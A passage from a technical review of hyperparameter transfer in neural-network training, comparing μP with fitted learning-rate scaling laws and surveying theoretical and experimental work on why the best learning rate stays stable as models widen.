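The models with the fitted rate did better at both sizes and stayed ahead through most of training. The team measured this with MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. They also trained both versions of the smaller target model on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text while lowering the learning rate. The fitted version then scored 43.51% on MMLU and 42.81% on CMMLU, compared with 42.23% and 40.58% for the μP version.

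To find out why, Zhou and colleagues tested whether different parts of the network need different learning rates. Starting from the best single rate, they tuned the rates for four groups of weights one at a time. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens with the four separate rates. Its loss in the middle and late stages of training stayed within 0.01 of the loss with a single rate.

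They also checked for the runaway growth in logits that Yang and colleagues had seen in SP as models widened. Neither the attention logits nor the output logits showed it when queries and keys were normalised, as is now common in Transformers. When they calculated the attention logits without this normalisation, the logits grew with width again. They conclude that newer architectures have removed much of the instability that μP was meant to fix.

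### How far the result counts against μP

The experiment shows that one full μP recipe performed worse than one fitted law. It doesn't show that the best learning rate failed to transfer, because the team did not sweep the learning rate for the target models trained with μP, although they did run the 4-billion-parameter model at several rates in SP.

It is also a weak test of scaling with width, because the 4-billion-parameter target was only 1.5 times as wide as its proxy and the 12-billion-parameter target only twice as wide. If the correct rule for hidden layers were 1/√n rather than μP's 1/n, the copied rate would be too low by a factor of 1.2 for the smaller target and 1.4 for the larger one. These errors are smaller than the gap between most neighbouring rates in the team's own sweep, and they seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

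Another part of the recipe may be at fault. Depth can't explain the result for the smaller target, which had as many layers as its proxy. One candidate is the rule for training length, which lowers the learning rate with the square root of the amount of data, somewhat faster than the power of 0.35 in the team's own fit. Other candidates are the tuned initial scale and the adjusted weight decay. The team did not test these parts separately.

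In *Complete-muE*, Peng, Dibua and colleagues at Adobe (2026) argue that plain μP lacks a variable for the number of tokens each expert processes in a mixture-of-experts model. If every token goes to 2 of 64 experts, each expert processes about 1/32 of the batch, and its gradients are noisier than those of the rest of the network. They derived a version of μP that covers this case, published four months after the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. They report that settings tuned on a model without experts stayed near the best for many mixture-of-experts designs, with a small drift.

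The finding about separate learning rates needs a closer look, because the best rates did move apart. In the team's search, they changed as follows between the smallest model and the 4-billion-parameter one, which is three times as wide and six times as deep:

| Weights | Best rate, 550 million | Best rate, 4 billion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and normalisation | 0.00105 | 0.00038 | 2.8 |
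| Readout | 0.00069 | 0.00029 | 2.4 |
| Router and experts | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 1.6 |
| Embeddings | 0.00195 | 0.00105 | 1.9 |
| One rate for all | 0.00088 | 0.00056 | 1.6 |

In the larger model, the best learning rate for the embeddings was nearly four times that for the readout layer. μP also gives the embeddings a higher rate than the readout layer, and Kalra and Barkeshli attribute much of μP's benefit to the higher embedding rate. The estimates for the embeddings are noisy and show no steady trend across the five model sizes. Still, the results in the table suggest that the best rate differs between layers, although using different rates hardly affects the loss at these widths.

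It is unclear whether this would also hold in wider models. The conflict between layers should grow with width, and the 4-billion-parameter model has a width of only 768, compared with 4,096 for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. A loss difference of up to 0.01 may also matter. In a Tsinghua University study of smaller models, closing a gap of 0.0066 took about 17% more computation.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that Adam's updates were about the same size in every layer, so all parts of the network learned equally well. This argument is less convincing, because the case for separate rates in μP is based on how much the updates change the activations.

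The team itself notes that its results cover only mixture-of-experts models and only the schedule with a long constant phase.

### When fitted laws miss

The Tsinghua study, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), is the closest thing to a reply, although it tests fitted laws and not μP. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the best learning rate fell more slowly at larger scales, so a straight-line law fitted to small runs predicted too low a rate for large ones.

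They also calculated how much extra training would make up for such errors. With about a fifth of the computation for one full run of the largest model, they could fit a law either to smaller models or to shorter runs of the same model. Both approaches predicted learning rates that were too low, and the largest model would have needed 8–9% more training to compensate. When they fitted the size of each step relative to the size of the weights instead of the learning rate, the extra training fell to 2.2% for smaller models and 1.3% for shorter runs. The Tsinghua team traces the curvature to the slow adjustment of the weights' size under weight decay.

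If the same curvature affects larger models, the law of Zhou and colleagues set the learning rate too low for their 12-billion-parameter target, but it still beat μP. The curve may bend differently in other set-ups. In tests with a different optimiser at the Korean company Kakao, a straight line fitted to shorter runs predicted learning rates 3–6% too high.

### What developers report using

Recent reports from developers and research groups use each of the two methods, and a mixture of them. *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), a study of models that read raw bytes instead of tokens, uses μP-style rules for a family of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters.

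Ant Group's Ling team fits formulas to predict the best settings. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,800 training runs, which took 200,000 hours on H800 graphics processors. The team found that the best learning rate depends on the total training computation and on the share of experts in use, and that sparser models do better with lower rates and larger batches. They tested the formulas on a 12-billion-parameter model that uses 1/64 of its experts at a time, a smaller share than in any model used for the fit. The predictions were close to the best values in a sweep, and closer than those of older formulas, including DeepSeek's.

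This law conflicts with the one from Shanghai. Tian and colleagues report that, for a given amount of computation, the best learning rate hardly depends on the split between a larger model and more data. That would require the same exponent for model size and data, but Zhou and colleagues found 0.22 and 0.35. The two teams used different optimisers, and only Tian and colleagues tuned the batch size as well as the learning rate. Fitted exponents may therefore hold only for the kind of training they were fitted to.

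Kakao combines μP for width with a fitted law for the amount of data. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first swept the learning rate on mixture-of-experts models from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters, an eightfold increase in width. The best rate shifted with width under SP but not under μP. Their simplified version of μP lowers the learning rate only for hidden matrices whose fan-in grows, and leaves the readout layer's rate unchanged. These runs used only 1.3 billion tokens, but the best rate was still the same for a 5.6-billion-parameter model and one twice as wide after 100 billion tokens.

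The team then chose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. They used a proxy with a quarter of the large model's width and 10.8 billion parameters, and trained it at five learning rates for about 500 billion tokens. The best rate fell steadily as the data increased. Extending this trend gave 0.000385 for the full run, a little under half the proxy's best rate at 500 billion tokens. The full run used about 98 times as much computation as all the proxy runs together, and its loss had no sudden spikes.

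A smooth run does not prove that the learning rate was the best one, and the prediction was for a run 20 times as long as the longest proxy run. Kim and colleagues tested their method only on a much shorter extrapolation, using runs of up to 350 billion tokens to predict the best rates near 500 billion, with an average error of about 4%. A direct check would have taken too much computation. They estimated that sweeping five rates for 10 trillion tokens on a model a tenth of the size would have used about half as much as the full run.

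Lingle lists Cerebras-GPT, BTLM, MiniCPM and xAI's Grok-1 among the older models that used μP. Cerebras applied it only to models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, although its largest model had 13 billion.

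## Why the best learning rate settles before the loss does

A proxy model must be wide enough that its best learning rate is close to the value it settles at as width grows, but narrow enough that its loss is still well above the target's, or there would be no reason to train the target. Lingle's largest set of runs met both conditions, since the best base rate on the grid was the same at every width while the loss kept falling.

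*Tensor Programs V* presents the best learning rate's settling before the loss as an unsolved theoretical puzzle. Yang and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-3-style Transformer at widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same constants. Wider networks always did at least as well as narrower ones, except for one brief period early on, so the loss was still improving at widths far beyond those at which the best learning rate had settled. Yang and colleagues suggested that the best rate is a coarse property of a network and converges quickly with width, while the function the network computes is a fine detail and converges slowly, but they did not explain why.

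If training approaches a limit as the width n grows, the best learning rate and the loss may both converge, but the existence of a limit doesn't determine which converges first. Hong and Wang (2025), in *On the Provable Separation of Scales in Maximal Update Parameterization*, prove that under μP some large-scale quantities settle sooner than individual weights, provided that the effects of width dominate training. However, they count overall performance among the quantities that settle early, so their result doesn't explain why the loss settles late.

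### A proof for deep linear networks

Hayou, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AISTATS conference in May 2026, gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges under μP in a network with many layers. The network has no φ:

f(x) = v · W_L … W₂W₁W₀x

Training updates only the L hidden matrices, W₁ to W_L, while W₀ and the readout weights v keep their initial values. Each update uses the gradient of the squared error over the whole dataset. Under μP's rules for SGD, the learning rate η of the hidden matrices doesn't depend on width.

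The proof treats the output as a function of η. One step subtracts η times a gradient from each hidden matrix, so multiplying out the new matrices gives a polynomial:

output after one step = initial output + c₁η + c₂η² + … + c_Lη^L

The coefficient c₁ collects the effects of changing one matrix at a time, c₂ those of changing two at once, and so on. With a single training example whose target is y, c₁ approaches L·k·y as the network widens, where k is the mean square of the input's entries, and the other coefficients approach zero. With two hidden matrices, for instance, c₂ contains the initial output as a factor, and under μP that output has size only 1/√n.

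For a very wide network, the output after one step is therefore ηLky, which equals the target y when η = 1/(Lk). If three matrices are trained and the inputs have size 1, the best learning rate is about 1/3 at any large width. Hayou derives a similar formula for any number of examples and shows that the best rate at width n differs from its limit by at most order 1/√n. In simulations, the difference shrank in proportion to 1/√n up to a width of about 1,024 and faster beyond that. Hayou has no explanation for the faster decrease.

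After the first step, the gradients depend on η, the higher powers no longer vanish, and there is no simple formula for the limit. The output is still a polynomial in η, though, and a theorem of Yang and Hu implies that its coefficients converge to fixed numbers, so the loss curve converges to a fixed curve. This curve falls as η first rises from zero and eventually grows without bound, so the loss is lowest at a positive, finite η. If only one value of η gives this lowest loss, the best rates at finite widths converge to it. The argument works for any fixed number of steps and requires only that the targets have some linear relation to the inputs, but it doesn't show how fast convergence is beyond the first step.

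In the standard parametrisation, the readout weights start √n times larger, and c₁ grows like n instead of settling. Hayou proves that the best learning rate after one step then tends to zero. In the simulations, it fell roughly like 1/n.

Hayou argues, without stating a theorem, that the best rate grows without limit under the neural tangent parametrisation. For this network, the rate seems to fail to converge for a different reason. The initial function has the same distribution as in the standard parametrisation, but the 1/√n multiplier on each hidden matrix makes the effective SGD step n times smaller, which cancels the growth of c₁. With one example, the best rate after one step is again about 1/(Lk). With several examples, it depends on the initial outputs, which are random and of size about 1, so it varies between initialisations even at infinite width instead of converging to a constant.

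The theorem covers neither nonlinear networks nor Adam, but in Hayou's experiments the best rate also settled in ReLU networks of 3, 9 and 27 layers trained with Adam. The theorem also doesn't establish that the best rate converges faster than the loss, and it would still hold if the best rate converged more slowly.

### Three gaps

For that comparison, *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) defines three quantities for each width n. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

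- The loss gap a is the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width.
- The hyperparameter gap b is the distance between the best setting at width n and the best setting at infinite width.
- The transfer gap c is the loss that an infinitely wide network gives up by using the setting that was best at width n.

The transfer gap is proportional to b², because a smooth valley is roughly a parabola near its lowest point. The loss gap also limits how large b can be. If the loss curves at width n and at infinite width differ by at most a at every learning rate, the lowest point of one can lie no more than 2a above the bottom of the other. So c is at most of the order of a, and b at most of the order of √a. (This assumes that the valley has a curved bottom. If it were flat, precise tuning would be pointless.)

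Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c vanishes faster than a. If a shrinks like n^(−α) and b like n^(−β), then c shrinks like n^(−2β), and transfer is fast exactly when

β > α/2

If α = 1, a network four times as wide has a quarter of the loss gap. The transfer gap falls by a factor of 16 if β = 1, but only by a factor of 4 if β = ½. In the second case, the extra loss from an imperfect learning rate stays the same fraction of the loss gap.

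### When tuning a proxy saves computation

The same condition determines whether tuning a proxy gives a better model than tuning the target directly with the same total computation F. Ignoring constant factors, suppose there is one setting to tune, a training run uses n² computation, and α = 1.

With direct tuning, a grid of learning rates with spacing s takes about 1/s runs. It misses the best rate by about s, which adds s² to the loss. Making s² much smaller than the 1/n loss gap between width n and infinite width gains little, so s should be about 1/√n. The sweep then takes about √n runs of n² compute each, or n^2.5 in total. A compute budget of F allows a width of F^0.4, which leaves the loss F^(−0.4) above the infinite-width best.

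Tuning on a proxy leaves half the compute budget F for a single run of the target, whose width then scales as F^0.5 and loss gap as F^(−0.5). The other half goes to a sweep at a smaller width n. A spacing of n^(−β) between learning rates is fine enough, since the proxy's best rate differs from the target's by that much anyway. The sweep's compute scales as n^(2+β), and the error in the learning rate adds on the order of n^(−2β) to the target's loss.

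| | Direct tuning | Proxy, β = 1 | Proxy, β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width used in the sweep | F^0.4 | F^0.33 | F^0.4 |
| Width of the final model | F^0.4 | F^0.5 | F^0.5 |
| Loss added by the error in the learning rate | F^(−0.4) | F^(−0.67) | F^(−0.4) |
| Final loss above the infinite-width best | F^(−0.4) | F^(−0.5) | F^(−0.4) |
| Reduction in this excess when F grows 10,000-fold | 40 times | 100 times | 40 times |

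At β = ½ the two methods tie, because the error in the proxy method's learning rate cancels the benefit of the wider model it produces. Since b is at most of order √a, a tie is the worst case for the proxy method, as long as the best setting converges under the parametrisation. This comparison covers only exponents, so at a realistic budget the constants could favour either method.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that α = β = 1 for one simple model, a linear regression on the outputs of random hidden units. The tuned setting in that model is the strength of a penalty on large weights, not a learning rate.

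### Slow transfer under μP

Ghosh and colleagues also found tasks on which μP does not give fast transfer. In one, the input is a list of 64 random numbers, and the label depends on whether its length as a vector is above the median. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learned this with Adam in μP. Its best learning rate drifted visibly as it approached a limit, and b shrank only about as fast as √a, which is the tie. They suspect the task itself is the cause. Such a network needs an enormous number of hidden units to represent this function accurately, so networks of ordinary width may not yet resemble the infinite one.

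The other example is more worrying for anyone who relies on a proxy. The target depended on the input only through a few directions, and the network was again a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with Adam in μP. At width 8,192 the best learning rate jumped abruptly, and the value that had been best for narrower networks was clearly a poor choice for wider ones. An engineer whose sweeps at several smaller widths agreed could have wrongly concluded that the learning rate transfers. The jump is consistent with the best rate eventually converging, because convergence doesn't determine what happens at any particular width.

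Nobody has reported a jump like this in a large language model, but the three gaps are practically impossible to measure in one. They refer to an infinitely wide network, and estimating α and β would require fine sweeps at many widths. The explanations for why transfer is usually fast are therefore based on smaller experiments. Kalra and Barkeshli propose other measures of transfer quality.

### Curvature that is the same at every width

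One explanation starts from the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss along some direction in weight space is ½λw², where λ is the curvature and w is the distance from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so training along this direction is fastest at η = 1/λ and diverges above η = 2/λ. If the largest curvature, known as the sharpness, is the same at every width, then so is the range of usable learning rates.

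During training, a neural network's sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a state called the edge of stability. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, tracked the sharpness of convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data. They rescaled the sharpness so that it refers to the base learning rate.

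Under μP, the sharpness curves of all widths nearly coincided throughout training while the losses drifted further apart, and the best learning rate transferred. In the neural tangent parametrisation, wider networks had lower sharpness, and the best rate did not transfer.

They measured the drift in another experiment, using a network of width 4,096 to stand in for the infinite one. The difference in loss between narrower networks and this one grew with training time t, faster than t^0.6. The difference in the largest eigenvalue of the network's kernel grew even faster, roughly as t², but the difference in sharpness shrank towards zero. So at least one quantity that matters for the learning rate settles while the loss is still changing with width.

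Noci and colleagues attribute the difference between the parametrisations to feature learning. The sharpness rises early in training because the kernel changes, so it rises less in wide networks under the neural tangent parametrisation, where the kernel barely changes. They show this mathematically for a two-layer linear network, in which a few summary quantities determine the whole course of training. Under μP, the equations for these quantities don't contain the width n, which affects only their starting values, by about 1/√n.

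The pattern held for Vision Transformers, which process images, and for GPT-2. Consistent with this pattern, the best learning rate shifted slightly late in training with cross-entropy, when the sharpness starts to fall again at a time that depends on width, even under μP.

All this is a correlation, and it calls for caution because training pushes the sharpness towards 2/η whatever η is. The sharpness would settle near 20 at a base rate of 0.1 and near 4 at 0.5. Networks trained at the same rate may therefore have the same sharpness simply because they share that rate, which wouldn't show which rate is best. However, Noci and colleagues found that networks of different depths could have matching sharpness curves below 2/η and still share their best rate.

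Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, show more directly that sharpness can't be the whole explanation. They studied a linear network with one trainable hidden matrix, where the error splits into independent components. Each component has its own curvature λ, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After many steps the component that shrinks most slowly dominates, so the best learning rate has to balance the two extremes:

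best η for long training = 2/(λ_max + λ_min)

The largest curvature determines the learning rate at which training becomes unstable, but the best rate also depends on the smallest curvature. If the curvatures run from 0.25 to 1.75, the best rate is 1, and each step multiplies the components with the smallest and largest curvatures by 0.75 and −0.75. If they run from 0.75 to 1.75, the best rate is 0.8. The sharpness is 1.75 in both cases, so training becomes unstable at the same rate, about 1.14.

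### Splitting the loss reduction in two

Ghosh and colleagues propose that a small number of directions in each weight matrix produce most of the reduction in loss during training, and do so almost identically at every width. The many remaining directions produce the further gains that come with width, but these gains hardly depend on the learning rate. On this account, the small set of directions determines the best learning rate, which therefore stays nearly the same while extra width continues to lower the loss.

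An invented example shows how this would work. Let x be the number of doublings by which the learning rate exceeds its best value in a narrow network, and suppose that the loss is

narrow network: 3 + 0.5x² − 0.2

wide network: 3 + 0.5x² − 0.6 − 0.05x

The term 3 + 0.5x² is the same in both networks. The rest of the formula lowers the loss by 0.2 in the narrow network and by about 0.6 in the wide one, where the reduction also depends slightly on the learning rate. This moves the best x from 0 to 0.05, which makes the best learning rate about 3.5% higher. Widening the network lowers the loss by 0.4, while keeping the old learning rate leaves the loss only about 0.001 higher than it would be at the new best rate.

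To test the idea, they needed to attribute the loss reduction to directions. In a small step, the loss changes by approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's gradient times its change. For a matrix with gradient G and update Δ, this sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of

½(GᵀΔ + ΔᵀG)

Each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction. Adding up the k largest in absolute value from every step, across all layers, gives the top-k part, and the other eigenvalues make up the remainder. The approximation would fail for ordinary training runs because the weights oscillate, so the team applied it to a running average of the weights. The sum then matched the actual change in loss almost exactly.

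They trained four-layer Transformers modelled on Meta's Llama on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using Adam and μP. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially the best at every width up to 2,048. The loss converged slowly, with a gap that shrank like n^(−0.52), so fast transfer needed only β > 0.26. With k = 60, the top-k part accounted for most of the loss reduction and was nearly the same at all widths, while the remainder grew with width, especially late in training. The remainder was also flatter than the top-k part when plotted against learning rates near the best one.

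This fits the hypothesis well, but for the comparison across learning rates, the team chose k with an algorithm that searches for a split with exactly these two properties, a stable top and a flat remainder. Such a split isn't guaranteed to exist, so finding one is still informative. The team acknowledges that the evidence is qualitative, and the "infinite" network they used is only 2,048 wide.

The team also linked the two parts to different training examples. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, they calculated which directions had reduced the loss on each image. Images that the network learned through the top few directions were visually simple. On the easiest quarter of the validation images, the best learning rate was almost the same at all widths and close to the best rate for the full set. On the hardest 5%, the best rate fell clearly as the network widened, and the copied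 rate did noticeably worse. A learning rate tuned on a proxy for average loss may therefore be a poor choice if performance on unusually hard cases matters most. The team did not repeat this experiment for language models.

### A different picture for Muon

The hypothesis predicts worse transfer when the loss reduction is spread over many directions. The Muon optimiser spreads it this way because it gives all directions of a matrix update roughly equal strength. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with Muon, the best learning rate moved more with width, and the rate copied from width 128 did visibly worse in the widest networks. Contributions to the loss reduction matched across widths only for about the first 10 directions, compared with about 60 for Adam. Each of the remaining directions contributed less in wider networks, but together they contributed more. Muon still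 reached a lower loss than Adam overall, so imperfect transfer was not a reason to avoid it.

Other results fit this explanation less well. In GPT-2 models trained on web text, Muon's best rate again moved more than Adam's, but the loss was so flat around the best rate that copying the rate across widths raised it hardly at all. Muon's split also looked more like Adam's near the best rate. The team then tried Dion, a related optimiser that can limit the equalising to a set number of directions. Capping that number at 128 greatly improved transfer, as predicted, yet the split still looked much like Muon's. They suspect that such optimisers need a different way of separating the stable part from the rest.

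Sakai and Imaizumi add a theoretical objection. In their linear network, the gradient at each step has only one direction, so the top-1 part always contains the entire loss reduction, yet transfer is fast for some datasets and not for others. Concentration in a few directions is therefore not enough for fast transfer. How the loss curve around the best rate changes with width also matters.

### Training for longer as the network widens

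So far the number of training steps T has been fixed. If it grows with width, as it usually does for language models, the loss curve changes with T as well as with n. Two studies from 2026 deal with this case for linear models.

In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer for Gradient Descent in Sketched Linear Regression*, Bietti, Ghosh and colleagues study a linear regression whose width is its number of features. They prove that transfer is always fast for a fixed T. If T grows too, transfer stays fast as long as T and n are far enough apart. The best learning rate then approaches the edge of stability. This agrees with the formula for the linear network, since 2/(λ_max + λ_min) is almost 2/λ_max when the smallest curvature, λ_min, is close to zero.

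Sakai and Imaizumi calculated how the three gaps depend on n and T when the data are fixed and the smallest curvature is not zero. Let q be the factor by which the slowest components shrink per step at the best learning rate. In the example with curvatures from 0.25 to 1.75, q was 0.75.

| | Fixed T | Growing T |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | 1/√n | T · q^(2T−1)/√n |
| Hyperparameter gap | 1/√n | 1/√n |
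| Transfer gap | 1/n | T² · q^(2T−2)/n |
| Transfer gap relative to loss gap | 1/√n | T/(q√n) |

The best learning rate is off by about 1/√n in either case, but the error matters more in longer runs. A slightly wrong rate makes the slowest component shrink by a slightly worse factor at every step, and this compounds over T steps. Transfer is therefore fast if T grows more slowly than √n. Simulations at widths from 256 to about a million agreed with the predicted exponents, although the runs with growing T had at most 16 steps.

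They also found a case in which transfer is never fast. If all components have the same curvature, one learning rate eliminates the whole error, and the loss gap and the transfer gap both shrink like n^(−T). Copying the learning rate still works very well in absolute terms. The only reason it doesn't count as fast transfer is that widening the network would reduce the loss so little.

The condition on T is demanding for language models. A network 16 times as wide could train for less than 4 times as many steps, whereas scaling the data with the number of parameters would require about 256 times as many. Sakai and Imaizumi prove only that meeting the condition is sufficient for transfer, so transfer may well survive longer training, but their theorem does not guarantee it for the runs where a mistuned learning rate would be most expensive.

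## Which of the parametrisation's changes make the difference

μP changes the initial size of the readout weights, the learning rates of individual layers and the divisor in attention, all at the same time. Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that no other parametrisation lets the best learning rate transfer, but their experiments compared the whole package with networks that had none of it. Later experiments changed one part at a time. With Adam, most of the benefit came from giving layers separate learning rates, and above all from a faster embedding layer.

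### Four parametrisations with separate learning rates

Everett and colleagues tested the claim on tens of thousands of Transformers. They combined four parametrisations (standard, neural tangent, mean-field and μP) with three kinds of optimiser: SGD, Adam, and a version of Adam that multiplies each update by the size of the weights, as Adafactor does. The models had eight blocks and widths from 128 to 16,384, which gave them 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 6.6 billion tokens of web text, nearly always without weight decay.

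Apart from their learning rates, the four parametrisations form two pairs. Moving constants between the multipliers and the initial weights turns SP into the neural tangent parametrisation, and μP into the mean-field one. The two pairs differ only in the readout layer, whose effective initial weights are √n times smaller in μP and mean-field. (The attention divisors also differ, but only by a constant, because every attention head had the same size.)

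The argument that μP is unique therefore depends on the readout layer. Yang and Hu assumed that changes in the last hidden activations line up with the initial readout weights, in which case SP can't learn features without its logits growing too, whatever the learning rates. Everett and colleagues assumed random signs instead, so that most of the change cancels. The logits then stay at Θ(1), and every parametrisation can learn features if each layer has the right learning rate. For SP with Adam, the rule is

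embedding: constant  hidden and readout: 1/n

These are also μP's learning rates. The team swept the base learning rate at every width, first with one rate for all layers, then with separate rates, and finally with a tuned constant for each type of layer. They found the constants at width 1,024, using 800 training runs per parametrisation, and reused them at all other widths. The largest models reached these losses:

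| Adam, 26.8 billion parameters | SP | Neural tangent | μP | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 2.625 | 2.592 | 2.727 | 2.638 |
| Separate rates | 2.576 | 2.615 | 2.646 | 2.630 |
| Separate rates, tuned constants | **2.572** | 2.591 | 2.599 | 2.633 |

With the tuned constants, the best base learning rate hardly changed with width n. It scaled as n^(−0.05) in SP, n^(−0.02) in the neural tangent parametrisation and n^(−0.06) in μP, a drop of at most about 25% over the whole range of widths. With one rate for all layers, SP's best rate scaled as n^(−0.95), falling by a factor of about 100 over the same range. Mean-field transferred less well, with an exponent of 0.26.

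SP with separate learning rates also beat μP. Its 15.3-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.594, slightly below that of the 26.8-billion-parameter μP model. Everett and colleagues point out that the 2022 GPT-3 comparison gave μP an advantage, because the μP model had separate learning rates and tuned constants and the SP model had neither.

The largest models were trained on only about a quarter of a token per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is 20. Longer training might change the ranking of SP and μP at that size.

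A low loss doesn't guarantee transfer. The team also tried exponents based on the assumption that the terms in a weight update's effect cancel like random numbers. Under this assumption, the hidden layers' rate in SP needs to fall only as 1/√n. These exponents slightly lowered the loss for the neural tangent parametrisation (2.581) and μP (2.590). But the best base rate then fell with width in SP, neural tangent and μP, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69. The losses were good because the team had retuned the rate at every width, which transfer is supposed to make unnecessary.

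The evidence for the other optimisers is less clear. SGD gave noisy losses above 3. Adam with updates scaled to the weights did well with the same constant learning rate for all layers, reaching losses between 2.57 and 2.58 in every parametrisation except mean-field. However, the best rate for the largest models was close to the highest stable one, so setting it slightly too high could make training diverge.

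### What the name SP covers

These results contradict the 2022 claim less than they seem to, because researchers define SP differently. Yang and colleagues' definition includes one learning rate for all layers and widths. Haas and colleagues also use one rate for all layers but let it change with width, and Kalra and Barkeshli make it fall as 1/n. Everett and colleagues use the name only for the initial weights and multipliers, and choose the learning rates separately.

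Their best SP models are therefore μP models with larger initial readout weights and a different constant in attention. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) also combines standard initial weights with μP's learning rates, and uses this combination in place of full μP. Nearly the same network can therefore count as SP in one paper and μP in another.

The disagreement is mainly about the readout layer. Experiments by Everett and colleagues are evidence against the claim that its initial weights must shrink in proportion to 1/n for the learning rate to transfer, but they support the claim that different layers need different learning rates.

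### Adam's ε

Parametrisations that are equivalent in theory can still perform differently. Everett and colleagues traced much of this difference to the ε in Adam's update, m/(√v + ε), which shrinks the steps once gradients become tiny. When √v has fallen to the size of ε, the step is half as large as it would be without ε.

Hidden-layer gradients shrink with width n as 1/√n in SP, 1/n in the neural tangent parametrisation and μP, and 1/n^1.5 in mean-field. Making a network 16 times wider therefore divides them by 4, 16 or 64 respectively, and as width grows, mean-field gradients are the first to become so small that Adam's ε affects the updates.

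The team had used an ε of 10⁻⁹. When they scaled it with each layer's gradient instead, the loss of the largest mean-field model fell from 2.633 to 2.590 and that of the neural tangent model from 2.591 to 2.576. The SP and μP losses hardly changed. SP and neural tangent, which should be equivalent, now differed by only 0.003. Setting ε to 10⁻¹⁵ everywhere worked about as well, but 10⁻³⁰ made the largest models worse.

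They also proposed a version of Adam without ε, called Adam-atan2, which replaces the division with

w ← w − η · arctan(m / √v)

The arctangent of a small ratio is almost equal to the ratio itself, and the arctangent of 1 is about 0.79. Multiplying all gradients by a constant doesn't change the result. The standard software function for this calculation also gives a valid answer when m and v are both zero.

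### Three measures of transfer

Since rewriting a fitted learning-rate law also makes the best rate about constant, a constant best rate alone doesn't show that one scheme is better than another. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore proposed three measures. They fit the losses from sweeps at several widths with one formula, in which ν is the base-2 logarithm of the base learning rate:

loss = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½ · C·n^γ · (ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²

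The first two terms give the best loss at width n, which approaches L∞ as the network widens. The last term is a parabola centred on the best learning rate, which approaches ν∞ at a speed set by β. The parabola's curvature scales as n^γ.

The fit error is the average squared difference between the measured losses and those the formula predicts. It is large when training is unstable and the curves are jagged, and any extrapolation is then unreliable.

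The robustness exponent is

κ = α − 2β + γ

At width n, an error of B·n^(−β) in the learning rate ν adds ½·C·B²·n^(γ−2β) to the loss, where C·n^γ is the curvature. Dividing this by A·n^(−α), the amount by which widening the network could still reduce the loss, gives a ratio proportional to n^κ, with κ = α + γ − 2β. If κ is negative, the added loss shrinks relative to the remaining gap as the network widens. When the curvature doesn't change with width (γ = 0), this is the condition for fast transfer, β > α/2.

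For example, let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. If β = 0.5, then κ = −0.4, and making the network 16 times wider reduces the relative effect of the error to about a third. If β = 0.2, then κ = 0.2, and the same widening increases it by about 74%.

A parametrisation's loss penalty is its L∞ minus the lowest L∞ in the comparison. It identifies parametrisations that transfer well but lead to worse large models.

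### The sixteen combinations

Under AdamW, SP and μP differ in four ways when SP includes a learning rate of 1/n for all layers:

| | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| LayerNorm learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Initial variance of the readout weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention divisor | √d | d |

Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these choices in GPT-style models with 12 blocks and up to about 1 billion parameters. They swept 20 learning rates and 8 weight-decay strengths at each of 8 widths from 128 to 2,048. In the main experiments, every model trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

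SP did better than its reputation suggests. Like μP's, its best learning rate approached a finite value. Its κ was clearly negative (−3.5, compared with −2.6 for μP), and its loss penalty was only slightly larger. The main difference was the fit error, which was 0.0034 for μP and about three times as large for SP because SP's losses fluctuated near the best learning rate.

The sign of κ is more informative than its exact value, which deserves little weight. When the best rate hardly moves, the formula can't distinguish very fast convergence from very slow convergence. Kalra and Barkeshli chose the fast solution in such cases and capped all exponents at 2, so a large negative κ partly reflects these choices.

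Changing one part at a time gave these results:

| Part | μP's version added to SP | SP's version put back into μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Instabilities disappear, and all three measures match μP's | Training becomes unstable |
| LayerNorm learning rate | Fit error about 10 times SP's, but the lowest loss of all at large widths | Almost no effect |
| Initial readout variance | Almost no effect | Unstable at small widths, robust at larger ones |
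| Attention divisor | κ rises to 0.5 | κ rises to 0.9, and the fit error is about as large as SP's |

Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was therefore enough to give SP nearly all of μP's advantage. The LayerNorm result fits Lingle's earlier finding that trainable normalisation weights with a constant learning rate could prevent transfer in μP.

The attention result is harder to interpret. Both networks did worse when their divisor changed, so neither divisor is better for both. Since the heads had d = 64 at every width, the two divisors, √d and d, differed only by a constant factor of 8. The effect therefore can't come from how the divisors scale with d, but it might come from the size of the attention logits relative to the other settings.

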